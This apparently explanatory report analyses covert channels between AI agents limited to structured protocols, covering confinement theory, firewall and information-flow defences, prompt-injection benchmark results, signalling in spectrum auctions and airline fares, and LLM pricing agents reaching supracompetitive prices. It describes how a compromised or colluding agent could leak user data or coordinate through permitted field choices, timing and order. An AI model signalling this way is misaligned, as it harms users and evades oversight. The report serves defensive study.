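# Covert channels between AI agents that may only use a restricted protocol

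## Covert channels and restricted protocols: the basic ideas

A covert channel is a way to send information through something not meant to carry it, against the system's policy. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973. Over the next two decades, designers of secure operating systems developed a procedure for finding such channels, bounding how much they can carry, deciding how much is acceptable, reducing the rest and auditing what remains. The same problem has now come up for AI agents, which act for a user and exchange messages with agents that other people run. Some developers limit those messages to a short form with fixed fields. A sender could still convey a medical history through a form that has no field for one, by choosing how and when to fill in the other fields.

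### Agents and restricted protocols

*Sapien* (2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that fetch information, for example by reading an email, or have effects outside the model, for example by making a bank transfer. A control program runs the model in a loop. At each step, it gives the model the user's request and the record of the steps so far, and the model either names the next tool to use or ends the task. Examples include commercial personal assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark, and the open-source OpenClaw. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents and that it works with little or no human oversight.

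An assistant of this kind is useful because it knows a lot about its user. It may have access to a calendar, financial records and health information, and it has to share some information to do its job, such as the dates when it books a hotel. One way to control what passes between the assistant and the outside is a restricted protocol, which is a closed set of message fields, each with permitted values or a fixed type, enforced by a program. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) defines such a protocol as a finite set of keys (the names of the fields), each with a list of valid values or a type such as a number or a date. The key for room type, for instance, accepts only "standard", "deluxe" or "suite". An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks every field and removes whatever the specification does not allow. There is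 no key for a free message. A few fields must hold text, such as hotel names, and the program replaces each name with a neutral label.

Abdelnabi and colleagues use this protocol on incoming messages, to keep manipulative language away from the assistant. A protocol of this kind can also restrict outgoing messages. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which an agent cannot open a network connection. Instead, it hands structured messages to a gateway, which checks each field before anything leaves. Their list of threats still includes covert channels that work through the frequency of calls, the size of outputs or differences in timing, and they say the gateway's countermeasures reduce the bandwidth of such channels.

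This report uses a small outward-facing protocol as its standard example. A booking assistant holds a user's private data and has to reserve a hotel room through a travel agent, an AI agent that works for a travel company. A checking program lets the assistant send only three fields: a room type (3 values), a star rating (5 values) and an arrival date (30 values).

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a setting much like this one, in which a customer runs a program that belongs to somebody else. The program, which he called the service, needs some of the customer's confidential data to do its work, and the computer already prevents it from reading anything more. The service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, which at least leaves the customer with wrong answers as evidence, or it may pass the data to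 its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem".

Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. In the crude ones, it remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes them to a file the owner can read, or sends the owner a message. Another route is the bill, which can carry information besides the price and which the owner has to receive a copy of. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero takes more far-reaching measures. The last route needs no message or file, because the service affects how fast the whole machine runs and another program can observe the change.

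Lampson sorted these routes into three categories. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can alter and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. The restricted bill is the closest precedent for the booking protocol, because both involve a permitted message in a fixed form that must reach an outsider for the job to get done.

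His first remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, but he dismissed it as impractical. He would instead let it call programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. For the channels that have to stay open, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into them. He admitted that letting the customer determine the bill seems absurd, but said industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the order. For a channel such as machine load, the operating system would have to make the program conform to the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity. Where that takes too many resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage may instead limit the channel's capacity.

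Masking doesn't suit agents well. If the user chooses the room type, rating and date, the booking assistant can't signal through those fields, but the user also has little reason to employ it. In most of the interesting cases the agent makes some of the choices, which is why Lampson's less strict alternative, bounding the channel's capacity, has stayed in use longer. Lampson also acknowledged that his list contained only the possibilities he had been able to think of, and he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

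### Storage channels, timing channels, side channels and oversharing

The terminology has changed since 1973. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen observed that specialists now used "covert channel" for storage and timing channels, and "information hiding" for the misuse of legitimate channels. In information hiding, the two parties may communicate only about certain subjects, and they hide forbidden information in the permitted content. By that usage, a room type chosen as a signal would count as information hiding. For agents, the wider sense of "covert channel", which covers both, is more practical because the same policy forbids leaks through message fields and through delays.

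A storage channel is a covert channel in which one party changes a stored value or message and another reads it. Millen recalled first encountering one just after he had proved mathematically that an experimental secure kernel satisfied its security model. The kernel's designer explained that a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof covered the rules for access to data, which did not apply to the quota. In the booking protocol, the values of the three fields can form a storage channel.

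A timing channel carries information in when events happen. The *covert timing channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes one party varying its own use of a system resource to affect the response time that another party observes. For the booking assistant, the simplest example is when it sends a request. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, found no fundamental distinction in theory between timing and storage channels. Gligor's working test is whether the channel depends on a common time reference, such as a clock. By that test, the order in which items arrive counts as a storage channel, because a receiver can read the order without a clock.

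A side channel differs from both in that nobody intends to send anything. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret from incidental features of a running program, such as its execution time, memory use or power consumption. For example, if the assistant takes longer to answer when its user has a long medical file to search, a travel agent that measures the delay learns something about the user. An observer may be unable to distinguish this from a deliberate timing channel by the delays alone. A fixed response time would prevent both kinds of leak, but examining the assistant's motives would not reveal a side channel.

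Much of what agents leak today involves none of these subtleties and comes from oversharing, which means putting more into a permitted message than the task requires. The usual standard for judging this is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested agents against that standard and found that they protect explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, much more reliably than softer facts about a person, such as their likes. In one of its cases, a human resources worker asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate using material from email and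 documents, and the agent violates contextual integrity in doing so.

If the booking form had a box for special requests, the assistant might overshare by writing that the user has a heart condition when "ground floor" would be enough. Anyone who read the message would see the fault. Narrower fields prevent much of this. In a covert storage channel, every message is of a kind the protocol is meant to carry. A reader who doesn't know what the parties have agreed sees "deluxe, four stars, 12 March" as a hotel booking, and a filter that looks for private data finds none because the text contains none.

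A channel is covert only in relation to a policy that it evades. The US National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines a covert channel as one that breaks a security policy "without violating the access control". Gligor concluded that if a program may release its user's data by legitimate means, it makes no sense to worry about how it might do so covertly. For example, an assistant that can email anyone does not need to use room types to leak data. Analyzing covert channels therefore becomes useful only after someone has blocked the ordinary ways of sending data out, which a restricted protocol is meant to do.

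### The prisoners' problem

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced what became the standard model of this situation. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read every one, and he expects the contents to be innocent. The prisoners accept and look for a way to communicate secretly through the messages he reads. Simmons called such a path a subliminal channel. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), which reviews methods for hiding messages in ordinary text, still opens its technical part with the two prisoners, now named Alice and Bob, and a warden who blocks the exchange and punishes them if anything looks suspicious.

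In the booking example, the assistant and the travel agent correspond to the prisoners, and the checking program corresponds to the warden. The program is much stricter than Simmons's warden in one respect, because the assistant can only pick from lists, while the prisoners could write letters in free prose. It is weaker in another, because it only checks that each field contains a permitted value, not whether the choice of value is suspicious. A user or an auditor who reads the record later may be able to judge that.

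The prisoners must also share something that the warden lacks. In the survey's formal version, this is a secret key. For two agents, it could be any convention that lets the receiver learn more from a message than its literal meaning, and a protocol designer cannot assume that no such convention exists. Someone who controls both agents could give them one, but experiments are needed to determine whether agents can develop one without help.

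### Bits, entropy and capacity

Bits measure how much information could pass between the prisoners. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 work that founded information theory, measures information by the range of messages the sender can choose from, regardless of what they mean. Choosing one of $M$ equally likely messages conveys $\log_2 M$ bits. A fair coin can land in two ways, so its result conveys one bit, while two coins can land in four ways and convey two bits. The room-type field has three values, so it can convey $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

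Possibilities are seldom equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to those cases by weighting each possibility by its probability $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, less than half that of a fair coin, because an observer can usually guess the result. If 80% of travellers book a standard room, 15% a deluxe room and 5% a suite, the entropy of the room type is about 0.88 bits. Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain and, for a given number of possibilities, greatest when all are equally likely.

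A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits per message or bits per second. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each worth five bits. At $n$ symbols per second its capacity is $5n$ bits per second, whatever the rate of its actual traffic. The difference between traffic and capacity matters when judging a protocol, because an assistant that misuses a field need not follow the ordinary pattern of use. Ordinary bookings may convey only 0.88 bits through the room type, but such an assistant could convey up to 1.58. Noise lowers the capacity, since Gligor counts only information that arrives without error, but it does not close the channel. Lampson had already pointed out that suitable coding gets information through as long as there is any effect on the receiver, though the rate may be very low.

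The task also reduces the most a sender can signal. If the user has asked for a suite, an assistant that books a standard room has failed at its job, and the user will notice. The sender can signal only through its free choice, meaning the options left once it has satisfied the task and the protocol rules. Shannon's conditional entropy corresponds to this free choice. It measures how uncertain the message remains to someone who knows the request, and Shannon proved that this knowledge never increases the uncertainty on average. A user who asks for "somewhere nice next month" leaves the assistant far more free choice than one who names the class of hotel and the day.

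These numbers are small, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is pregnant, and an assistant makes many bookings. The numbers are valuable because anyone can calculate them by counting the options a protocol leaves open to the agent, without knowing what the agent is trying to do. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which proposes a monitor for everything an agent sends out, adopts the older literature's view that a claim about a covert channel is a claim about capacity and needs a figure. It also describes an agent's policy as an opaque, non-deterministic model. Nobody can inspect such a model and certify that it will never signal.

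### Two questions about the booking protocol

The booking protocol allows 450 different messages, so each can carry a little under nine bits. This raises two questions. The first is whether the assistant can leak the user's data to the travel agent through bookings that all pass the check. Security engineers use the term exfiltration for moving information to a party not entitled to it. Here the sender has a secret to move, and the bound on capacity gives the minimum time the transfer must take.

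The other question is whether two agents can collude, that is, coordinate against the interests of those they serve or against the rules they work under. The assistant and the travel agent might agree on a more expensive room than the user needs. The assistants of several travellers might also divide the cheap dates among themselves, which is collusion if the rules require them to compete. Collusion may involve no private data and can require very little communication, since a single bit is enough to accept or decline a plan that both sides already know. A channel whose capacity is low enough to protect a medical file may therefore still have enough for collusion.

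## What a structured protocol guarantees, and against whom

How well a restricted protocol protects a user depends on who is trying to move information through it. A threat model has to specify who holds the secret, who would send it, who would receive it, and what each of them can see. In the booking example, the assistant holds the user's data, the travel agent receives the requests, and the checking program can read every field but not the reason for any choice. The receiver may also be someone other than the addressee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's web search can show up in a website's visitor statistics, where an outsider may be able to observe it.

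The dual-firewall design of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the best-documented restricted protocol for agents, addresses the problem of a well-meaning assistant that is talked into oversharing. An assistant that is trying to get data out poses a different problem.

### The threat behind the dual-firewall design

In their setting, a user gives an assistant a task, such as planning a trip to Berlin on a budget. The assistant can read the user's records, send emails and change appointments. It then talks for several turns with a service provider's agent, which may be cooperative, self-interested or hostile. A hostile agent tries either to extract information the task doesn't require or to steer the assistant into something the user doesn't want, such as an expensive upgrade or a cancelled appointment.

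*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), the benchmark behind the tests described below, specifies that the attacker, an outside agent, can only talk to the assistant and cannot alter its model or instructions. The assistant therefore holds the secret and sends it by mistake, in plain words. Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards can find the leak.

### The two firewalls

The design puts one filter between the outside agent and the assistant, and another between the assistant and the user's data. The first, called the Language Converter Firewall, turns the outside agent's prose into the restricted protocol, which Abdelnabi and colleagues write as

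$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T})$$

for its keys, values and types. A star rating, for example, has to be a whole number from 1 to 5. A composite format joins several typed parts, as in a stay that runs from one date to another. The protocols for travel, real estate and insurance have between 112 and 217 keys each. A language model drafted them from harmless conversations only, because examples of attacks might have led it to include keys that no honest party needs, such as one for a full medical history.

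Each incoming message passes through three stages. First, a language model reads the prose and fills in the fields. The designers chose a model over a conventional parser because agents can phrase a price or a date in too many ways to list. A hostile message might manipulate this model, so the security argument does not rely on it. Second, the checking program, which is deterministic (it always treats the same input the same way), removes whatever the protocol does not allow. Third, the program replaces names with labels, so a hotel whose name contains an instruction to the assistant arrives as "hotel_3".

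In one worked example, a travel agent offers two hotels in Berlin, then asks what the user usually spends on travel and where the user works, saying that corporate rates might save 15–20%. The model's draft includes a field for the employer question and another for the sales argument. The program deletes both because the protocol has no keys for them. The prices and ratings get through, as does the question about spending, which has a key in the protocol.

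A structured protocol guarantees the form of a message. No attacker, however capable, can word a message so that it creates a new key or puts a sentence into a number field. But a value can have the right form and still be false. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that an outside agent can enter invented ratings or prices, and that the assistant may have less reason to suspect a fabricated offer that comes without a sales pitch.

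The guarantee also covers only incoming messages, which are converted to a structured format. The assistant replies in natural language. A program replaces the labels in the reply with the real hotel names, but no closed set of fields limits what else the reply contains.

Privacy of outgoing data depends on the second filter, the Data Abstraction Firewall. When the assistant looks something up in the user's data, a separate language model rewrites the result before the assistant receives it, following rules for the domain. This model receives only the raw data and the rules, not the outside agent's messages or the assistant's query, so the attacker cannot influence it through the conversation. In one example, it replaces a street address with "departing from Paris area" and two medical checkups with two dates on which the traveller is unavailable, and it removes a passport number.

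For covert channels, this second filter may matter more than the protocol, because an assistant that never received the passport number cannot signal it by any route, whatever its motives. The assistant can still signal whatever the rules let through, such as the strawberry allergy and the need for wheelchair access in the same example. The filter is also a language model applying written rules, so it lacks the deterministic guarantee of the incoming check. Several abstracted facts may together identify a person, as the designers concede.

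### What the ConVerse tests measured

ConVerse contains 864 attacks, of which 611 target private data and 253 try to induce unwanted choices or actions. They cover travel planning, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each domain. The outside agent offers genuine options from a database of 158 to 184, and it works its attack into the negotiation with a plausible reason. In a typical case, it asks for the user's retirement plans, saying this will help it find a home that suits an active lifestyle. Gomaa and colleagues sort the targeted data into three groups by relevance: data unrelated to the task, data that is related but unnecessary, and data that is useful but should be shared in less detail, such as "needs guest accommodation" instead of the guests' names and habits.

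A judge model, GPT-5, compares the assistant's messages with prepared extracts of the private data to decide whether an attack succeeded. This works for detecting oversharing, but it would miss a covert signal, which contains no such extract.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the attacks on four models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each run, the same model played the assistant, the outside agent and the user's simulated computer environment. In travel planning, the two firewalls together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 88.51% to 7.77%. For the other three models, the rate fell from between 28% and 67% to between 7% and 9%. Averaged over all three domains, the protection was somewhat weaker, with 10.20% of privacy attacks still succeeding against GPT-5 and 16.77% against Claude Sonnet 4. The average quality rating of GPT-5's travel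 plans rose slightly with the firewalls in place.

The researchers also tested each firewall alone, using GPT-5 in travel planning:

| Configuration | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Language conversion only | 20.67% | 1.09% |
| Both firewalls | 7.77% | 3.26% |

The most informative privacy result here is for language conversion alone, which prevented about three quarters of the leaks. This firewall does not limit what the assistant may send, but it removes the requests that prompted those leaks. When an outside agent asked for the user's prescriptions, supposedly to check them against the risks of diving, the travel protocol had no key for the question, so the assistant never saw it. Most of the attacks evidently worked by persuading an honest assistant. An assistant that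 wanted to leak would not need to be asked, so the 7.77% does not estimate how often it would succeed.

Abstracting data protected privacy better than only withholding it. AirGapAgent, an earlier defence, passes each item in full or blocks it, depending on its relevance. In tests on two of the travel users, an adapted version let 67.3% of privacy attacks succeed, compared with 5.5% for the dual firewall. It failed most often on data that the task required in some form.

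The researchers then examined every attack that still got through. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant gave the right kind of information in too much detail, for example "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None of the privacy failures involved a message that defeated the checking program. About three quarters of the remaining security failures came from outside agents that offered valid products the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. Those offers passed because every field was correct and relevant. This is the closest the tests come to a covert channel, because the outside agent uses its choice among permitted values against the user without breaking any rule the program checks. However, the choice influences the assistant and doesn't carry secret information.

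The discussion of limitations covers false data, re-identification, domains that are hard to reduce to fields, the quality of the learned rules, and networks of more than two agents, but it does not mention covert channels, timing or collusion. It also states the assumption that the user's own files are trustworthy. If that assumption fails, instructions planted in a document the assistant reads could turn it against its user, and the incoming firewall would not check them because it handles only the outside agent's messages.

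### Designs that track information flow

Another family of designs uses information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label that anything derived from it inherits. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent this way, called FIDES. Its labels record who may read the data and whether the source is trustworthy. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. The agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it, and may take an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Because it is hard to determine which parts of its input a model used, the model's output inherits the labels of all of them.

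The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outside data contains planted instructions. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent without policy checks and none against FIDES with its checks on.

Under strict labels, the program would block the booking itself, because once the booking assistant has read the user's medical file, every value it picks inherits the file's label, and the travel agent is not a permitted reader of that file. Someone therefore has to exempt certain values, and FIDES has a mechanism for this that closely resembles a restricted protocol. It ranks data types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom, through choices from a fixed list, to free text at the top. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer through because it conveys at most one bit. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus*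 that the FIDES evaluation did not use this exemption. They also object that an auditor looking at a single run cannot tell a harmless exempted value from a leak, which is equally true of every field of the booking form.

FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", meaning that secret data do not flow directly into anything an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who observes which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a limited amount about the secrets. Their model does not cover timing or the length of network packets. They considered a stronger property, noninterference, under which secrets have no effect on what outsiders see, but judged it too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. They also treat the language model itself as trusted. The check on recipients does not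 depend on that trust, but an untrustworthy model could use the indirect routes that the check leaves open.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads the untrusted material and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add one. For example, if the plan is to book a deluxe room if the hotel has a pool and a standard room if it doesn't, the hotel's web page can determine which room is booked, but it cannot cause an email to be sent to a stranger.

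A branch that depends on a secret raises the same problem in the other direction, because an outsider who sees which booking went out learns something about the secret. *PolicySniff* (2026) reports that Debenedetti and colleagues analysed leaks of this kind, leaks through errors that change the agent's later actions, and an example that uses a clock. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks the influence of conditions and handles the first two cases as presented, and its interpreter provides no clock. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) states that the design does not address side channels, which seems too strong given that analysis. It also makes the narrower point that checks on data flow do not in themselves stop leaks through timing, repetition or errors. That point agrees with the distinction in *PolicySniff* between controlling an agent's tool calls and controlling everything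 an observer can measure.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking misses some indirect flows and does not extend to the code that restarts a failed run. Their own system has a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference, although the proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes. Strictness can also make a system less useful. Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

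Putting several protected agents together can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that when one CaMeL agent delegates to another, untrusted data from the first can reach the second as part of its instructions. Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately. Averaged over five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and in none with the remedy. The tests had no policy on where data may go, so the figures measure resistance to hijacking and provide little evidence about confidentiality.

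### Compromised senders and colluding agents

A compromised sender holds the secret and is trying to pass it on. Planted instructions may have taken it over, its training may have gone wrong, or its supplier may want the data, as the owner of Lampson's service did. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* assumes this threat and notes that the usual defences (lists of approved destinations and scanners for sensitive content) do not check whether a harmless-looking message is itself a covert channel.

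Against such a sender, the restricted protocol has to apply to outgoing messages, and it can guarantee only a limit on how much information they carry. The outward check on the booking form restricts each message to one of 450 possibilities, so a medical file cannot leave in a single request, though some information can still get out. Zhao and colleagues, who use fixed fields for sensitive output, identify two remaining channels besides timing and size: the choice among legitimate contents and the decision whether to make a call at all. They aim to leave only low-bandwidth channels that a defender can model and monitor.

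When two agents collude, the receiver also cooperates and can reply. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) models agents that share a hidden state and exchange messages that comply with the policy on the surface. Its verifier admits only messages that pass a fixed set of checks, including canonicalisation, but Tailor shows that leakage persists wherever the policy allows more than one valid message. The dual firewall's main strength helps little here, because the receiver needs no persuading. Data abstraction may not help either, since collusion need not involve private data. Incoming fields now matter as much as outgoing ones, and a price field accepts far more values than a room type.

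The table compares the three threats, assuming that a deterministic program checks the fields of messages in both directions.

| | Manipulated honest agent | Compromised sender | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | The assistant, for its user | The assistant, for its user | Either agent; there may be no user secret, only a plan |
| Who sends it | The assistant, by mistake | The assistant, on purpose | Both, in turn |
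| Who receives it | The outside agent | The outside agent, or anyone who can observe the messages | The other agent |
| What the receiver sees | The content of the messages | Values, order, timing, and whether a message arrives | The same, plus a convention that the checker lacks |
| What the protocol guarantees | No persuasive text reaches the assistant, and no free text leaves | A limit on how much the values in each message can carry | The same limit, in each direction |
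| What stays open | False values, unsuitable but valid offers, too much detail in permitted fields | Choice among valid values, order, timing | The same, and a single bit may be enough |
| Main sources | Abdelnabi and colleagues; Gomaa and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Tailor |

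## Signalling through permitted moves: auctions, air fares and AI agents

A restricted protocol limits what a compromised or colluding agent can send, but the agent can still choose among the permitted values and could use that choice to communicate. The oldest evidence of such signalling comes from people. In the 1990s, American companies bidding for radio spectrum, and airlines publishing their fares, could submit only structured entries to a shared system, and some apparently used those entries to negotiate. Language models have since kept prices high together in simulated markets without exchanging messages, and in July 2026 a large group of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating.

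### Bids as messages in the spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies in 1994. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC offered 1,479 licences at once, three in each of 493 local markets, to 153 registered bidders. In each round, a bidder could raise the price of any licence it was eligible to win. The auction continued until a round passed without a new bid, which took 275 rounds.

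The auction protocol was strict. A bid consisted of a licence and an amount in whole dollars, and the amount had to meet a minimum, usually 5, 10 or 15% above the highest bid so far. The bid form had no space for a comment. But after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, so all the rivals could see it.

The amounts were also more precise than the auction needed. Each market had a number of up to three digits, and many bids ran into the millions, so putting a market's number in the last three digits cost a bidder almost nothing. Cramton and Schwartz use the term "code bid" for a bid whose last digits refer to a market. In their main example, USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain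 it, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and could see from the digits that USWest was punishing it for bidding on Rochester. After McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest outbid it in another Iowa market in the same way, and won Rochester.

Coded digits made signalling easier, but bidders could signal without them. When NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for a licence in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on which NextWave had held the highest bid for about a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and gave up Canton. Cramton and Schwartz call this a "retaliating bid". They concluded that the ending "011", which looks like a code, was only a signature that NorthCoast put on many of its bids. An auditor who searched for suspicious digits would have flagged the ending, but the signal was the choice of licence.

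To find out how common signalling was, they wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for cases in which a rival outbid a bidder on one licence and the bidder soon displaced that rival from another, in which the bidder had shown no recent interest. The program flagged 559 bids from round 40 onwards. The researchers checked these by hand, removed those with an unclear motive, and added code bids from the whole auction, which left 37 episodes. In 19 of them, the signalling bidder won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Code bids succeeded in 12 of 23 episodes and retaliation without a code in 7 of 14, so the success rate was almost the same with or without the digits. The count probably misses some of the most effective signals, because the researchers dismissed as coincidence several cases in which a rival gave way after a single bid.

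Only six of the 153 bidders started more than one episode, but those six won 476 licences, about 40% of the spectrum on sale when measured by the population covered.

The effect on prices is harder to establish. Cramton and Schwartz used features of each market, such as population density and the number of early bidders, to predict what the licences won through signalling would have cost without the signalling. They estimate that signalling cost the government $12.3 million or $17.5 million, depending on the statistical model, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They argue that this understates the harm. Bidders signal where competition is already driving prices up, so those licences would have been expensive anyway. The threat of retaliation may also keep rivals away from licences on which no signal appears.

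They therefore also compared what the six bidders paid for all their licences with what the other bidders paid. Any bidder could buy licences in the D and E blocks, but the FCC reserved the F block for small companies.

| Price per person covered | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|
| D and E blocks, average paid | $2.52 | $4.34 |
| D and E blocks, other bidders without Sprint | $2.52 | $3.58 |
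| D and E blocks, adjusted for market characteristics and Sprint | $3.06 | $4.41 |
| F block, average paid | $1.67 | $1.65 |
| F block, adjusted for market characteristics | $1.23 | $1.47 |

Sprint did not signal and paid far more than anyone else, which exaggerates the raw price difference. The adjusted prices imply a discount of about 31% on the D and E blocks and 16% on the F block, though the paper's text gives 36% for D and E in one place and 25% in another. The six may have paid less for other reasons, for example because they were more skilful or wanted licences that others valued less. Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence as circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended. The Rochester digits are hard to explain as an accident, but the estimate of what signalling cost the public is much less certain.

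The FCC responded with "click-box" bidding, in which it computes an increment for each licence after every round and bidders choose how many increments to add. Measured as for the booking protocol, three freely chosen digits allow 1,000 endings, or just under 10 bits per bid, while a menu of nine increments would allow about 3.2 bits. The change removed nothing useful from the auction, because nobody needed to bid $313,378 instead of $313,000.

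Click-box bidding does not prevent retaliation, because bidders can still retaliate through which licence they bid on and when. With 1,479 licences on sale, the choice of licence alone can carry up to 10.5 bits, slightly more than the digits did. The FCC cannot remove this choice, because bidders need it to take part in the auction. A bidder who retaliates does risk having to buy the licence. Cramton and Schwartz noticed that AT&T used a code bid early in the auction and later retaliated without one, perhaps to avoid attracting the FCC's attention. They expected such signalling to continue under the new rules and recommended bringing in more competitors, since the discount was smaller where competition was stronger.

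### The airlines' fare database

In the second case, airlines distributed their fares electronically through a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they owned jointly. On 21 December 1992 the US Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement*, the complaint alleged that they had conspired to restrain competition in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

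The allegation centred on two date fields. A "first ticket date" is the earliest day the public can buy a ticket at a given fare, and a "last ticket date" is the final day. Airlines often entered fares with a first ticket date in the future. The Justice Department said that this let them discuss and agree on a higher fare before customers could buy tickets at that price. An airline could propose an increase and see whether the others entered the same one, without losing sales in the meantime. The airlines allegedly used last ticket dates in a similar way to negotiate the end of discounts.

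Investigators estimated that the exchanges cost passengers up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1994), and Justice Department officials said they had found more than 50 incidents. Anne Bingaman, who headed the department's antitrust work, compared the exchanges to the conversations conspirators usually have by telephone or in hotel rooms. The airlines settled, so these claims were never tested at trial.

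United and USAir settled first and agreed to stop using first ticket dates. ATP and the other six airlines (Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest and TWA) accepted almost identical terms on 17 March 1994. One difference was that the later judgment allowed airlines to publish last ticket dates through ATP in specified circumstances (Federal Register, 1994). An airline can use a last ticket date honestly, to tell customers when a sale ends.

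The settlement made signalling more expensive. Without future first ticket dates, customers can already buy any fare in the database, so an airline that raises its price alone loses business until the others follow. The airlines could still read each other's fares and react to them. The restrictions also needed enforcing. The court entered the judgment in August 1994, and in August 2004 the Justice Department asked for American to be held in civil contempt, according to the department's *U.S. v. American Airlines* case page. That dispute ended in another settlement the following month.

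Unlike Simmons's prisoners, the bidders and airlines needed no shared secret. The FCC's market numbers were public, and any airline could understand a rival's proposed fare. Rivals could work out a signal's meaning from context, and so could regulators. Two agents that have never met might therefore still be able to signal to each other, and someone who examines the record afterwards may be able to recognise the signals, as Cramton and Schwartz did.

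### Pricing agents with no message channel

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer began the experimental work on language models with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. They had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them to coordinate. They still reached supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competition would produce, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

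Each agent tended to raise its price after its competitor raised one and to lower it after a cut, so each was reacting to the other's public behaviour. The agents' written plans also showed concern about starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers inserted such reasoning into the plans, and prices rose significantly. This test is the stronger evidence, since high prices alone might only show that the agents were bad at pricing.

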